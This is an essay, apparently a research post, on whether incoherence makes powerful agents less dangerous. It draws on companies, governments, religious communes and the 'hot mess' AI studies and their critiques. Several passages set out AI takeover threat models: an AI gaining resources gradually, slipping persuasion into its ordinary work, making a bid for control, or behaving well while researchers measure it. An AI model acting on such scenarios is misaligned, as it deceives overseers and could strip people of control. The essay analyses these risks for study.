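The experiments support Soares up to a point. Groups of three did worse on the Linda question than they would have if the best-informed member had always prevailed, and adding more people does not reliably produce a better thinker. Grace similarly observes that if several people can solve mathematics problems of difficulty nine but nobody can solve a ten, humanity as a whole can't either. But this applies best to problems that need a single insight. People can combine into organisations that build aircraft or run a postal service, and power often depends on that kind of work. Soares's remark explains why a company is not a superintelligence, but not how much cleverer than a company an AI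 would have to be before people lost control of it.

*Governments pose larger risks than corporations* objects that Grace picked the wrong organisations. If the greatest danger comes from the most powerful AI systems, the proper comparison is with the most powerful human organisations, which are governments. Governments have built nuclear arsenals and apparently come close to using them several times, and some have seized great power and brought disaster on millions of people. In the comments, the post's author imagines advising another Earth where no organisation is larger than a family, and says it would be a mistake to tell its people only about our experience with corporations.

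The post also suggests that corporations may be safe partly because governments restrain them. No government would let a company own nuclear weapons, though some companies might want them. The history of the East India Company gives this some support. It was a British trading firm that raised a private army and ruled much of India until the British government took over in 1858. So the good behaviour of modern companies is weak evidence that powerful agents with imperfect goals are safe when nothing stronger restrains them. Some of Grace's readers add that it is too early to call corporations harmless, since they are building advanced AI.

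A narrower version of Grace's argument survives these replies. It shows that having goals, seeking power and being imperfectly aligned are not enough to produce a catastrophe, because companies have all these traits. But it doesn't show that low coherence keeps companies under control. Companies carry out plans better than people do, and the main restraints on them seem to be stronger organisations and their own staff, who can refuse orders, leak documents or resign.

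Such refusals are a form of organisational incoherence, and they can matter a great deal. During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine to force it to the surface. According to one officer on board, the captain wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, helped to talk him out of it. An AI system, or a team of identical ones, might have no dissenter like Arkhipov.

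## How do religions and ideologies get many people to act together?

An employer can replace an engineer who loses interest in bridges, but most large religions and political movements have far more followers than staff. These followers live in different countries, mostly never meet, and have their own jobs, families and changeable wishes. Yet well over a million Muslims travel to Mecca for the same few days every year.

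A doctrine helps many people act together by giving each believer the same instructions separately. People who accept that the pilgrimage falls in a certain month can agree on when to go without a manager or the voting procedures that cause trouble in courts and committees. But giving everyone the same instructions doesn't ensure that they follow them. In a community that shares its food, a member who skips the harvest still eats, and someone who joined for the meals can claim to share the others' beliefs.

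### Costly displays

One solution is to make joining so unpleasant that only committed people will do it. In *My Spiritual Journey Part 5*, the biologist David Sloan Wilson gives the example of a painful initiation, which nobody would endure unless they intended to stay. Suppose a winter of free meals is worth 20 to a drifter, and a lifetime in the community is worth 100 to a believer. If newcomers must first give up something worth 30, the drifter stays away and the believer still joins. *Why aren't we all hutterites?*, named after a Christian group that holds its property in common, discusses William Irons's theory that religious behaviour is a "hard-to-fake" sign of commitment.

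*Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (Sosis and Bressler, 2003) tested the theory on 83 communes in the nineteenth-century United States, 30 of them religious. Communes make a good test because they collapse if members won't work for each other. The study recorded the rituals and restrictions each commune imposed on its members, and how long it lasted. The religious communes lasted much longer, and the more they demanded, the longer they lasted. Extra demands made no such difference among secular communes (Patheos, *Why religious communes succeed and secular ones fail*, 2009).

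Richard Sosis also studied 200 communes from the same century. According to Opus' *How can secular churches survive*, 39 per cent of the religious ones were still going after 20 years, compared with 6 per cent of the secular ones. If the risk of collapse was constant, it was about 5 per cent a year for religious communes and 13 per cent for secular ones.

This confirms only half of the prediction. Wilson notes that the theory isn't specific to religion, so demanding rules should have helped secular communes too. Sosis's explanation is that believers regard religious rules as sacred. A secular commune that bans coffee has to give a reason, which members may reject. This is plausible, but Sosis proposed it after seeing the result. Another possible explanation is that long-lived communes had more time to accumulate rules, but it is then unclear why the secular ones didn't show the same pattern.

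The evidence from modern communes is weaker. *Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (Bader, Mencken and Parker, 2006) traced 454 American communes from 1995 to 2000. Of the religious ones, 86 per cent survived, compared with 78 per cent of the others. But religion had no statistically significant effect once the analysis allowed for a commune's size, age and land ownership, among other things. Joining fees and compulsory income sharing, which are both costly demands, had no significant effect either.

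I would not count this as a refutation.

The analysis covered only five years and, because of missing data, only 233 communes. The sample also left out monasteries and Hutterite colonies, which are among the strictest communities in the country. The best estimate was still that religious communes had about 50 per cent better odds of surviving, but it was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

Bader and colleagues also describe an older theory, by the sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge, about why religious communes might last. Members of a secular commune expect a better life now, so a few bad winters count against it, but members of a religious commune expect their main reward after death. A doctrine like this keeps the group's aim stable over time, because events can hardly show that the aim has failed.

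### A god who watches

Screening does little about members who believe sincerely and still cheat. Neighbours in a village will notice the cheating, but strangers in a city may not. *Religion and Morality* sets out the theory of the psychologist Ara Norenzayan and colleagues that belief in a watching, punishing god deterred cheating that other people might miss. On this theory, groups with such gods lost less to cheats, grew larger and spread their beliefs by conquest, conversion or example. Norenzayan and colleagues treat this as one of several routes to large-scale cooperation.

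In *Moralizing gods, impartiality and religious parochialism across 15 societies*, Lang, Purzycki and colleagues (2019) tested part of the theory on 2,228 people, including Hadza foragers in Tanzania, Hindus in Mauritius and Buddhists in Siberia. In one game, a player sat alone with 30 coins and two cups, one for the player and one for an unknown person of the same religion in a distant village. Before placing each coin, the player mentally picked a cup and then rolled a die with two colours. One colour meant the coin went in the chosen cup, and the other meant it went in the opposite one. Nobody could catch a cheat, but honest players would put about 15 coins in each cup on average.

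Players also answered four questions about whether their god could and would watch and punish people. Those who answered yes to all four had 26 per cent higher odds of giving each coin to the stranger than those who answered no to all four. Someone who would otherwise have given away 13 coins would give about 14.7. When players could divide ten coins as they liked, those with the same belief gave the stranger up to 1.25 more coins. Belief in a god who rewards people had no such effect.

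These differences are modest and correlational. Lang and colleagues also reminded some players of their god, for example by holding the game in a temple. These players were no more generous to distant fellow believers than players who got no reminder, and the effect on how they treated people of other religions varied from place to place. Belief in a watching god may therefore lead people to treat more people fairly, but often only those who share their religion.

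### Ritual and punishment

Sosis and the economist Bradley Ruffle studied ritual in Israeli kibbutzim, some religious and some secular. Two members of the same kibbutz, who did not know each other's identity, could each take money from a shared envelope of 100 shekels. If they asked for more than 100 between them, they got nothing. Otherwise, whatever they left grew by half and they split it equally. Each shekel left in the envelope became 1.50 for the pair, but the person who left it got back only 0.75.

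In the religious kibbutzim, where men but not women have a duty to pray together three times a day, men took less than women. In the secular kibbutzim, men and women took about the same amount. Since the religious men and women shared a doctrine, the difference suggests that praying together increases cooperation beyond the effect of belief, although the men who prayed most may have been more cooperative to begin with.

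Punishment has clearer experimental support. The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter put students in groups of four and gave each of them 20 units of money. Every unit a student put into a joint project paid 0.4 to each member, so the group received 1.6 in total but the contributor lost 0.6. Without punishment, contributions fell over repeated rounds. They rose when students could pay one unit to take three from another member, even though nobody was grouped with the same person twice.

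But punishing people is a burden, so everyone would rather leave it to others. A doctrine helps here too, because believers may think that their god will do the punishing, or that they have a duty to report a sinner even if they suffer for it.

### Did moralising gods come first?

If belief in gods who watch people helped to create large societies, it should appear in the historical record before those societies do. In *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history*, Whitehouse, François and colleagues (2019) used Seshat, a databank on past societies, to argue that such gods appeared only after societies had grown to about a million people.

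*Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods* (Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues, 2021) found that, for 490 of the 801 observations, Seshat had no information about whether people believed in moralising gods. The 2019 analysis had counted all 490 as societies without such gods. Most of the gaps concerned smaller societies without writing. In Hawaii, the first recorded moralising gods coincide with the arrival of Europeans who could write the beliefs down. The result reversed when Beheim and colleagues left out the unknown cases, and also if they moved each god's first appearance back by one century.

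Whitehouse and colleagues retracted the paper in July 2021, after their own reanalysis weakened its conclusions (Retraction Watch, 2021). They then expanded the databank and published a new version, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data* (Whitehouse, Francois and colleagues, 2022), which again concluded that the largest increases in social complexity came before moralising gods appeared.

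A companion paper, *Explaining the Rise of Moralizing Religions* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2021), offers a reason why complex societies and moralising religions go together. The researchers scored religions on seven features, such as whether punishment falls on the guilty person and whether it applies to rulers. On average, the scores rose about 300 years after a society had passed a level of complexity typical of 200,000 people. Cavalry, better weapons and more productive farming predicted both complexity and moralising religion, but complexity and moralising religion did not predict each other. The result held when the researchers dropped cases where people's beliefs were unknown instead of inferring them.

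This evidence is much better than the retracted paper's, but it doesn't settle the dispute. Weak forms of supernatural punishment appeared about 1,000 years earlier on average than religions mainly concerned with morality, and people without writing may have held such beliefs even earlier. Both teams also had a stake in the answer, since Norenzayan was among the critics. If the later papers are right, rulers could build large states without a moralising god, though belief in one might have helped hold those states together afterwards.

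### The Latter-day Saints

Joseph Smith founded what became the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints in New York State in 1830. He taught that Christ would soon return and that believers should gather in one place to build a holy city. Converts in Lancashire and Denmark sold their belongings and set out for towns they had never seen.

Many of the people closest to Smith did not stay loyal. Three men had signed a statement, printed in the Book of Mormon, that an angel had shown them the golden plates from which Smith said he translated the book. By mid-1838, all three were outside the church. Several of the twelve apostles had turned against Smith after a bank he helped found collapsed. In 1844 William Law, a former deputy, printed a newspaper that exposed Smith's secret polygamy. Smith, who was also the mayor, had the press destroyed. State authorities jailed him for it, and a mob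 killed him.

The church then split. Some members followed James Strang to Wisconsin, and others later gathered around Smith's son, who rejected polygamy. The largest group followed Brigham Young to the Salt Lake Valley in 1847. By the time the railway arrived in 1869, roughly 70,000 people had made the journey.

Many Mormon settlers did not live by their church's teachings. The church lent poor converts the fare and expected them to repay it so that others could travel, but many never did. An 1833 revelation had advised against alcohol, tobacco and hot drinks, and for decades many members, including some leaders, ignored it. In 1856 the leaders were so worried that they sent men from house to house with a list of questions about people's sins. Yet the settlers still dug canals and founded hundreds of towns. Those who drank, defaulted or left had their own reasons and no common aim, while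 new arrivals kept coming to the same place because of the doctrine they shared.

### A goal, or just growth?

The church may have spread because its doctrine made people recruit others, rather than because it pursued a goal for all those years. The two explanations predict different behavior when growth conflicts with doctrine.

Young's church publicly defended polygamy from 1852. Congress outlawed it, and in 1887 passed a law to seize much of the church's property. In 1890 the church's president, Wilford Woodruff, advised members to obey the law, and the church later began to expel those who took additional wives. Within about 70 years of its founding, the church had reversed one of its most distinctive commands and stopped urging converts to move to Utah, the practice that had brought its people west. It now has more than 17 million members.

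The Shakers, another American sect, required celibacy and kept to it as their numbers fell from several thousand to a handful. In this respect they were more stable over time than the Latter-day Saints, but they had far less power. Woodruff deliberately acted to save the church, so its survival was not blind luck. But movements that put doctrine before survival tend to disappear, like Alchian's travellers on the roads without petrol. The large movements that remain may look as if they had always aimed at growth, even if few of their members ever did.

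Whether the church was pursuing a goal or merely expanding mattered little to the people it displaced, such as the Utes, whose well-watered valleys the settlers took.

### Why movements split

Secular political movements can also keep their direction despite disagreement. In October 1917 the Bolshevik leadership voted ten to two for an armed uprising in Russia. The two opponents, Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev, objected so strongly that Kamenev published their doubts in a newspaper. Lenin demanded their expulsion, but the party kept them. It took power about a week later and soon gave both men senior posts, though Stalin had them shot in 1936.

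The Bolsheviks and the Mensheviks had read the same books and wanted the same revolution, but they split in 1903, partly over how much a person had to do to show their commitment before they counted as a party member.

Doctrine makes such splits easy because nobody owns it. A believer who falls out with a church can take the whole scripture and accuse the leaders of betraying it, while an employee who falls out with a firm can't take its factories. Sacred rules are also hard to compromise on, because a dispute over whether God commanded polygamy has no middle position, unlike a dispute between two departments over a budget.

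Enforcement holds members to the common aim, but it also produces rivals. Smith's attempt to silence Law led to Smith's death and a contest over who should replace him. When the church gave up polygamy and began expelling people who continued it, some of them founded their own churches, and each side could claim to have stayed faithful.

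## Are more capable entities less coherent?

Sohl-Dickstein argued in 2023, using a small survey as evidence, that more capable entities tend to have more internal conflict. A church with 17 million members has more room for quarrels than the last few Shakers, and a multinational has more than a family bakery. If this pattern holds generally, advanced AI could also be incoherent, and perhaps less dangerous as a result.

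### The survey

Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 scientists he knew. All had a PhD or were working towards one, and most had done research in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them wrote one list each: well-known machine learning models of varying capability, non-human organisms, well-known people of varying intelligence, and institutions such as companies and governments. The lists named 60 entities in total. Five of the scientists then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and another six ranked them by coherence. One of the five had also written the list of organisms.

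The first group answered the question "How intelligent is this entity?" In their instructions, "intelligent" meant capable and "explicitly not" competent, so they were to try to ignore how effectively an entity used its intelligence.

The coherence question had three versions, meant to make it less ambiguous. Raters judged how well they could explain an entity's behaviour as "trying to optimize a single fixed utility function", how well it fitted "a coherent and self-consistent set of goals", and how far the entity was "not a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". When ranking a machine learning model, they were to consider how it behaved on tasks after training.

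Sohl-Dickstein did not tell the raters his hypothesis, and he shuffled the list for each of them. Each rater ranked only one of the two qualities, so that they would not think about how the two were related.

Living creatures, including people, that ranked higher on average for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. The same was true among organisations and among machine learning models. Raters also considered the models far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence, but comparisons between categories are less reliable. At least one rater ranked every organisation above every individual human for intelligence, lacking a better way to compare them.

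The raters largely agreed about intelligence, but their coherence rankings differed wildly. The trend was still larger than the error bars on the averages, but six well-informed people who order the same 60 things so differently may not all be ranking the same quality. Sohl-Dickstein himself wrote that the disagreement should make us suspicious of what the question measured.

### Industrial accidents

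He concluded that AI research was unlikely to produce a machine that pursues the wrong goal with superhuman skill. An incoherent AI could still do harm, but the harm would be more like an industrial accident or misinformation. Hägele and colleagues later gave the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but starts reading French poetry instead, and the plant melts down.

Sohl-Dickstein also expected an incoherent AI to give more warning than a supercoherent one. A supercoherent AI with a slightly wrong goal might cooperate until that goal conflicted with human interests, whereas developers would notice incoherence at every stage. This is less reassuring if an AI can hide its aims, because it could also pretend to be incoherent.

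He called the survey a pilot because it collected the opinions of a few people with similar backgrounds. He noted that the trend could reverse at some level of intelligence, if very intelligent entities examine their own behaviour and make it more coherent. People may do something like this when they found an organisation with a mission. He suggested treating such a reversal in AI systems as a warning sign. He also noted that raters might mistake behaviour they can't follow for behaviour without a purpose. For example, crows may be as coherent as sea anemones but seem less so because people understand less of what crows are doing.

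Sohl-Dickstein wanted later studies to replace opinions with measurements. Researchers could estimate how much of its food or time an animal devotes to things unrelated to survival and reproduction, or how much of its money a charity spends on things unrelated to its mission. They would still have to decide whether fundraising is part of the mission, but their disagreement would be about something specific.

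### What were the raters judging?

Several critics think the raters were judging simplicity. A simple thing is easy to describe as if it had one goal. A ball rolling downhill minimises its potential energy, and Sohl-Dickstein himself used a thermostat to illustrate supercoherence without intelligence. But a thermostat will run the heater all day beside an open window. This would look self-defeating in a person, who could close the window, but in a thermostat it looks like a limitation. Similarly, a thirsty rat in a box might pull a lever to get water and an oak tree would not, yet the oak seems more coherent because its behaviour is easier to summarise.

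The wording of the coherence question may have added to the raters' disagreement. The first two versions suggest an entity with one definite aim, while the third is about whether its actions defeat each other, which is closer to execution coherence. Consider a woman who is raising three children, running a bakery and restoring a canal boat, all successfully. A single utility function could in principle cover everything she wants, but few raters would think of her as having one. She would probably do badly on the first version and well on the third. A man who resolves every January to learn the piano and gives up every February would do badly on the third, even though his aim is simple. Raters who weighted the versions differently would therefore produce different rankings.

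Another suggestion was that intelligent entities behave in more varied ways because they live in more varied environments. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern replied that amoebas live nearly everywhere people do, and that ants have spread much further than sloths. Gwern argued that people do more kinds of things than amoebas in the same places because complicated behaviour gives them power. If raters counted this variety as incoherence, they gave people lower coherence ratings for behaviour that helps make them effective.

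The organisations raise a separate problem, because people who list institutions will mostly think of notable ones. Suppose that intelligence and coherence are unrelated, so that out of 400 organisations, 100 have both, 100 have only intelligence, 100 have only coherence and 100 have neither. If organisations become well known by having either quality, the list will include all but the last 100. Half of the 200 intelligent organisations on it will be coherent, compared with all 100 of the unintelligent ones. The list will then show a negative relationship between intelligence and coherence that doesn't exist among organisations in general. The same selection could have affected the well-known machine learning models. It is a poor explanation for the animals, since people can think of animals that don't seem intelligent or coherent.

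Sohl-Dickstein also had a reason for his hypothesis that does not depend on the survey. Acting only in pursuit of one goal is a very strong constraint, and complex systems are harder to constrain than simple ones. This argument is plausible for a system that nobody is trying to shape, but less convincing for AI, because developers work hard to make their systems finish long tasks, and customers reward them for it.

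### Bleach and amoebas

Even if the survey was right about coherence, it did not test whether less coherent entities do less harm. This is Gwern's main criticism, made in the same comment as the parody in which humans are too incoherent to threaten amoebas. Gwern also gives the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, which may be less coherent than a simple program that labels pictures but still easily beats weaker players. Similarly, the United States Congress may rank near the bottom for coherence, but its laws bind people who rank much higher.

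A weaker claim is that incoherence makes a powerful agent somewhat less dangerous than its power would suggest. Gwern replies that this means little until someone can say how much less dangerous, and how quickly incoherence has to grow to offset growing power.

Gwern also compares powerful agents to large insurers. Suppose each policy costs an insurer £1,000 a year on average, with a standard deviation of £1,000, and claims are independent. With 100 policies, the expected cost is £100,000 and the standard deviation is £10,000, or 10 per cent. With 10,000 policies, the expected cost is £10 million and the standard deviation is £100,000, or 1 per cent. The larger insurer's costs are more predictable in percentage terms, but in an equally unusual bad year they exceed the expected cost by ten times as much. Similarly, a more powerful agent could make mistakes in a smaller share of what it does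 and still make much bigger ones.

The parody is less damaging to Sohl-Dickstein's conclusion, because he never claimed that incoherent AI would be harmless. For amoebas, being killed when somebody cleans a sink is quite like an industrial accident. But people can respond to an industrial accident by closing the plant, holding an inquiry and changing the rules, whereas amoebas can't do anything about bleach. The comparison with industrial accidents is therefore reassuring only if people remain powerful enough to respond, and Sohl-Dickstein later said in discussion that losing control of a collection of hot messes was a worryingly plausible risk. A comment on *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* makes a similar point with an imaginary person who feels safe because advanced AI will be "an extremely powerful machine that has various conflicting goals".

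### Multiplying capability by coherence

Among his caveats, Sohl-Dickstein noted that an entity could become less coherent and still get better at achieving its objectives. He gave a rough formula:

effective capability = capability × coherent fraction,

where the coherent fraction is the share of its capability that the entity applies coherently. One of his critics independently proposed multiplying intelligence by coherence and calling the result "general competence factor". The critic argued that the classic arguments about AI risk survive if one substitutes this for "intelligence" throughout.

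Suppose one entity has a capability of 10 and a coherent fraction of 0.8, so its effective capability is 8. Another has a capability of 1,000 and a coherent fraction of 0.2, so its effective capability is 200. The second entity wastes most of its capability but is still 25 times as effective as the first.

More generally, suppose capability grows *k*-fold, from *C* to *kC*, while the coherent fraction changes from *f* to *g*. Effectiveness falls only if

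*kC* × *g* < *C* × *f*, or *g* < *f*/*k*.

In the example, *k* is 100, so the second entity would be less effective than the first only if the coherent fraction dropped from 0.8 to below 0.008. If every tenfold increase in capability halved the coherent fraction, effectiveness would still grow fivefold each time.

The survey can't show whether the coherent fraction falls this slowly, because it collected only rankings. A ranking can place a crow above a sea anemone without showing whether the crow is twice as capable or a million times as capable. The same negative trend is therefore compatible with effectiveness that rises, stays level or falls as intelligence increases. Sohl-Dickstein recognised this ambiguity and called for experiments to resolve it. Humans are an obvious case in which effectiveness rose, if the raters were right that we are less coherent than simpler animals.

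The formula shows how much coherence a growing entity can lose without becoming less effective, but it doesn't account for what happens to the rest of the entity's capability. An AI with a capability of 1,000 and a coherent fraction of 0.2 might leave the other 800 idle. It might also use some of the 800 to undo its own work, in which case its effective capability would be below 200. Or it might spend the 800 on several unrelated projects, which could still harm people even though the formula leaves them out.

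A single fraction also can't distinguish between kinds of coherence. One worker might give a fifth of her effort to a job every day, while another gives it all her effort on Mondays and none for the rest of the working week. Both have a coherent fraction of 0.2, and they would finish digging a ditch at about the same time. But if the job is guarding a gate, the second worker leaves it unguarded from Tuesday to Friday, and the first may fail every day because a fifth of her effort isn't enough to guard it.

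Finally, the formula assumes that we can measure capability separately from coherence. People usually judge an agent's power by what it gets done, and an incoherent agent gets less done. Gwern points out that estimates of power may therefore already reflect incoherence. Multiplying them by a coherent fraction would then count incoherence twice.

### Errors that vary

Hägele and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, measured incoherence in AI systems instead of relying on opinions about it. They gave models each task about 30 times or more and divided the error into two parts, error = bias² + variance. Variance comes from differences between a model's answers to the same task, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time has only bias. Their measure, "error-incoherence", is variance divided by total error, so it runs from 0 to 1. They tested reasoning models from mid-2025, such as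 Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of error that came from variance. Model size had no consistent effect. In one family of models, error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest. Error-incoherence differs from all four kinds of coherence in people. It resembles the random error that psychologists find when somebody answers the same question twice, and it does not measure whether a model has lasting aims.

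In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), a critic writing as RobertM objected that the researchers defined "incoherence" in a narrow technical way but drew conclusions that relied on its ordinary meaning. Their measure, error-incoherence, is the fraction of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the model improves. Suppose one model has a squared bias of 0.20 and a variance of 0.20, while a better model has a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.04. The better model has an eighth as much error, but its error-incoherence is 0.8 rather than 0.5. RobertM gives a more extreme example, with almost no bias and a little variance, and asks why anyone should infer that such a model would not pursue goals against their interests.

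Sohl-Dickstein replied that he would much rather have that model. If it pursued a goal nobody had trained it to pursue, the goal would at least vary between copies and over time. If an AI secretly and consistently worked towards its own goal, its errors would show up as bias. But RobertM argues that a deceptive AI would behave well while researchers were measuring it, so its few remaining errors could look incoherent. That seems right for these experiments, since their tasks had known correct answers, and an AI that wanted people to trust it would try to answer correctly.

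There is also some doubt about what the link with longer reasoning means. Harder questions need more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues compared shorter and longer attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but less consistent. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* proposes that a long chain of plausible reasoning can support more of the possible answers than a short one can. If so, the pattern might come from the questions and be weak evidence about the models.

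One of the paper's authors conceded part of the criticism in a reply to *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. The author agreed that calling the measure "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name, and accepted that some of the writing had overstated what the results implied about superintelligence. The term "error-incoherence" comes from the revised paper. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the accompanying blog post and called parts of it sloppy, but defended the paper.

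### Relative and absolute coherence

In the discussion of RobertM's critique, another participant suggested distinguishing two kinds of coherence. *Relative coherence* is how well an entity's parts work together compared with how well the same parts could work together if slightly rearranged. *Absolute coherence* is the ability to make many things work together at all.

A string quartet may play almost perfectly together, while an orchestra of 90 has a late horn and two violinists who disagree about the tempo. Small changes would improve the orchestra more, but it can play a symphony and the quartet can't. The participant's own example is Google, which can do far more than when it had fewer than ten employees but is probably less coherent in the relative sense. Babies can do only about five things, and they use them quite efficiently to get fed and go to sleep, whereas adults leave many more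 opportunities unused.

Learning can also increase ability while reducing relative coherence. A student who crams a textbook may be able to solve the problems in it without seeing how the new theorems relate to anything else she knows. She is better at mathematics than before, but her knowledge fits together less well.

Sohl-Dickstein's raters may have been judging something close to relative coherence, at least when they thought about self-undermining behaviour. Absolute coherence probably matters more to a weaker neighbour. The participant imagines a young civilisation of orcas that could live beside a nematode worm, a human or the first AI substantially more intelligent than humans. The orcas should choose the worm, even if it has the highest relative coherence of the three.

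A powerful agent could use some of its ability to become more coherent, but other uses of that ability may serve its aims better. Another participant argued that if one agent is sufficiently more intelligent than another, it could permanently disempower the other despite being less coherent. How much an agent gains from becoming more coherent depends partly on what it wants. An agent with modest aims may achieve them before the benefits outweigh the effort, but one with unlimited aims has more reason to deal with its internal conflicts early, because everything it does afterwards will benefit.

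## How much coherence would an AI need to endanger people?

An AI with unlimited aims would have good reason to sort out its internal conflicts, but it might do great harm without sorting them out. It could harm people as a side effect of work it does well. It could gain resources little by little until people had hardly any say in what happened. Or it could deliberately try to take control. These need very different amounts of coherence:

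| | Side effect | Gradual gain | Bid for control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice consistency | Little | Little, unless others exploit its contradictions | Little |
| Consistency across situations | None | Only in wanting resources | High, because it has to hide its aim in every setting |
| Stability over time | None beyond the current task | Years or decades, but only in wanting resources | Until it has control, perhaps weeks or years |
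| Execution coherence | For one task at a time | For one job or deal at a time | For the whole plan |

### Harm as a side effect

Even a very simple system can do harm as a side effect. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* describes an agent that learned to chop trees as fast as possible in a place where they were plentiful, which led to deforestation in new surroundings. The agent needed enough execution coherence to fell a tree, and somebody had to leave it running, but it did not need goals that persisted from one week to the next.

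More capable systems could do the same on a larger scale. In a comment on Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), Kokotajlo imagines AIs that get politicians to legalise heat pollution from robot factories. The fusion-powered factories build copies of themselves across the sea floor until the oceans boil, though each factory only has to finish building the next one.

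Some people think a very effective but incoherent AI would be more dangerous than a coherent one with slightly wrong goals, because so few of the things a powerful system might do are good for people. This is plausible if the AI finishes what it starts, but less so if it abandons every project halfway.

Side effects also become harder to sustain once people object. People would notice the sea warming long before it boiled, and would try to repeal the law or cut off the factories' supplies. To keep the factories spreading, some AI or person would have to defend them for months against adapting opponents, which takes much more coherence than building a factory. Side effects are therefore most dangerous when they happen too fast for people to respond, or when people depend on the cause too much to give it up, as with fossil fuels.

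### From thermostat to maximiser

Grace places goal-seeking systems on a spectrum that starts with a thermostat, then a thermostat with a better algorithm, then one that also controls the windows. A system near the other end would take any worthwhile opportunity to keep a room at 68°F, up to "building a vast mining empire". She doubts that this is a single scale, because a system might judge its options very consistently without any tendency to make itself more consistent.

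Grace concedes that people, who may not be very far along the spectrum, are already close enough to maximisers to be alarming. But she thinks many possible systems, which she calls *weak pseudo-agents*, could make some outcome much more likely while behaving less like maximisers than people do. One example is her house-tidying robot made of reflexes. If most useful AI were like this, many systems would seem to be trying to do things but would rarely do anything shocking.

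This is reassuring about AI systems less coherent than people, but not about any that reach human levels of coherence. Grace says that some amount of goal-directedness, more than a rock's and no more than a maximiser's, must be enough for disaster, but that the usual arguments for AI risk don't establish how much. People who cite incoherent humans think the human level is enough.

One of them imagines breeding octopuses to be good at reading and predicting text from the internet. They would become much more like people than wild octopuses are, but it would still be frightening if they grew cleverer than us and began to run important systems. Human groups often struggle for influence without being maximisers, so the octopuses might too. In reply, a defender of Grace's scenario agrees that extinction doesn't require maximisers, but thinks it would most plausibly come from maximisers or from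 systems that greedily seek influence. The danger then depends largely on whether an agent with muddled aims would seek influence steadily.

### Changing aims and a constant need for money

An AI with inconsistent aims might still seek power consistently, because the same resources are useful for conflicting aims. Similarly, a man may want to turn a field into a nature reserve on some days and a golf course on others, but he wants to buy the field every day. His conflict only gets in the way once he owns the field and has to decide how to use it.

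Suppose a woman saves £10,000 a year and changes what she is saving for every January. If she wants a yacht one year and a vineyard the next, she can't afford either at first, and after ten years she has £100,000. If she wants things that cost £10,000, such as a piano or a motorbike, she can buy one every year and will have no savings left. So a person whose aims keep changing builds up wealth only if the aims are expensive or she keeps putting them off.

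She might also behave differently if she saw the changes coming. If she cares only about the opera house now but knows that next year she will want to spend the money on vines, she has a reason to put down a deposit on the opera house, or to lock the money away so that she can't spend it on vines. People seldom go this far, perhaps because they expect their aims to last or are happy to let their later selves choose. An AI might not be happy to let its later self choose, and would then have less reason to save. But it might also be as bad as people are at predicting changes in its aims.

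The woman is also less incoherent than she looks. She has held down a job and wanted money for ten years, so at least one of her aims is stable, even though it is only a means to the others. The example therefore shows that a stable aim of this kind may be enough to gain power, but not that an agent could gain power without any stability over time. Having such an aim takes much less coherence than a utility maximiser has. Many people have one, and there is no obvious reason why an AI could not.

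*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* objects that inconsistent values restrain one another, because a plan that looks excellent by one standard often looks terrible by another. It calls this inconsistency "not a bug, but a feature". On this view, an agent with many values might want money all its life and still reject most of the ruthless ways to get it.

How much competing values protect other people depends on what the values are. Greed, vanity and laziness can restrain one another without making a person kind to the neighbours. Competing values didn't stop people from hunting mammoths to extinction, though those people presumably had as many of them as we do.

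The same paper argues that no machine could maximise anything in the real world. An AI that wanted to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to deal with hurricanes, rust, termites and nesting birds as well as people. It would also have to work out how the remedies interact, since replacing wood with metal prevents termite damage but allows rust. The list never ends, so no computer could get through it. This is a good argument against perfect maximisers, but it doesn't rule out an ambitious agent that relies on rules of thumb and acts without a complete list of obstacles, as Cortés did.

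### Trade, conquest and slow loss of control

An agent that always wants more may still prefer to get it lawfully. Matthew Barnett, also commenting on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, argues that an AI that wants paperclips could sell its labour and buy an enormous number of them. A war for control of the world would be wasteful and might end with the AI's destruction, and other AIs with different goals would fight back. Barnett points out that people already live among billions of others who don't share their values, and that violent attempts to take over are far rarer than one would expect if different values were enough to cause them. Even if conquest were easy, an AI would not attempt it if it expected to end up with slightly fewer paperclips as a result.

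Trade protects people less when the other side is much stronger. Grace notes that particularly evil people mostly behave tolerably because it is in their interests, but she expects incentives to restrain fewer kinds of values as creatures become more capable. An AI that could do every job better than people and had nothing to fear from their courts would have less reason to bargain with them.

Barnett also concedes that the argument doesn't cover a peaceful loss of control, in which people hand power to AIs over time. Kokotajlo's extreme example is an ideology so persuasive that people willingly starve to support a growing robot economy. Barnett thinks most realistic cases would be more ambiguous, since it is hard to tell good-faith persuasion from propaganda about the future.

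How much coherence an AI would need to make gradual gains depends partly on its legal rights. An AI with a bank account could accumulate money, like the woman with the expensive dreams. Grace thinks it more likely that the owners of AI systems would keep the proceeds. A system might still gain a little influence through its work, for example by writing an advertisement that sells the product and also slightly furthers its own goals. But one advertisement would achieve very little, and thousands of them, written for different customers about different products, would have to further the same goals or their effects would cancel out. So an AI that could not own anything would need much more consistency across situations than one that could.

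People could also lose control gradually without any AI aiming for it. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* argues that it is unnatural for an intelligent system to maximise a single fixed goal. One commenter replied that less coherent AI might still disempower people over 20 to 40 years through its effect on the economy. No system would have to keep an aim for that long. Companies could replace workers and managers with AI one at a time because each replacement was profitable, and later replace that AI with a newer version. But the commenter did not expect the process to finish, because they thought someone would work out how to build a strongly coherent AI about five years into it.

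### A deliberate bid for control

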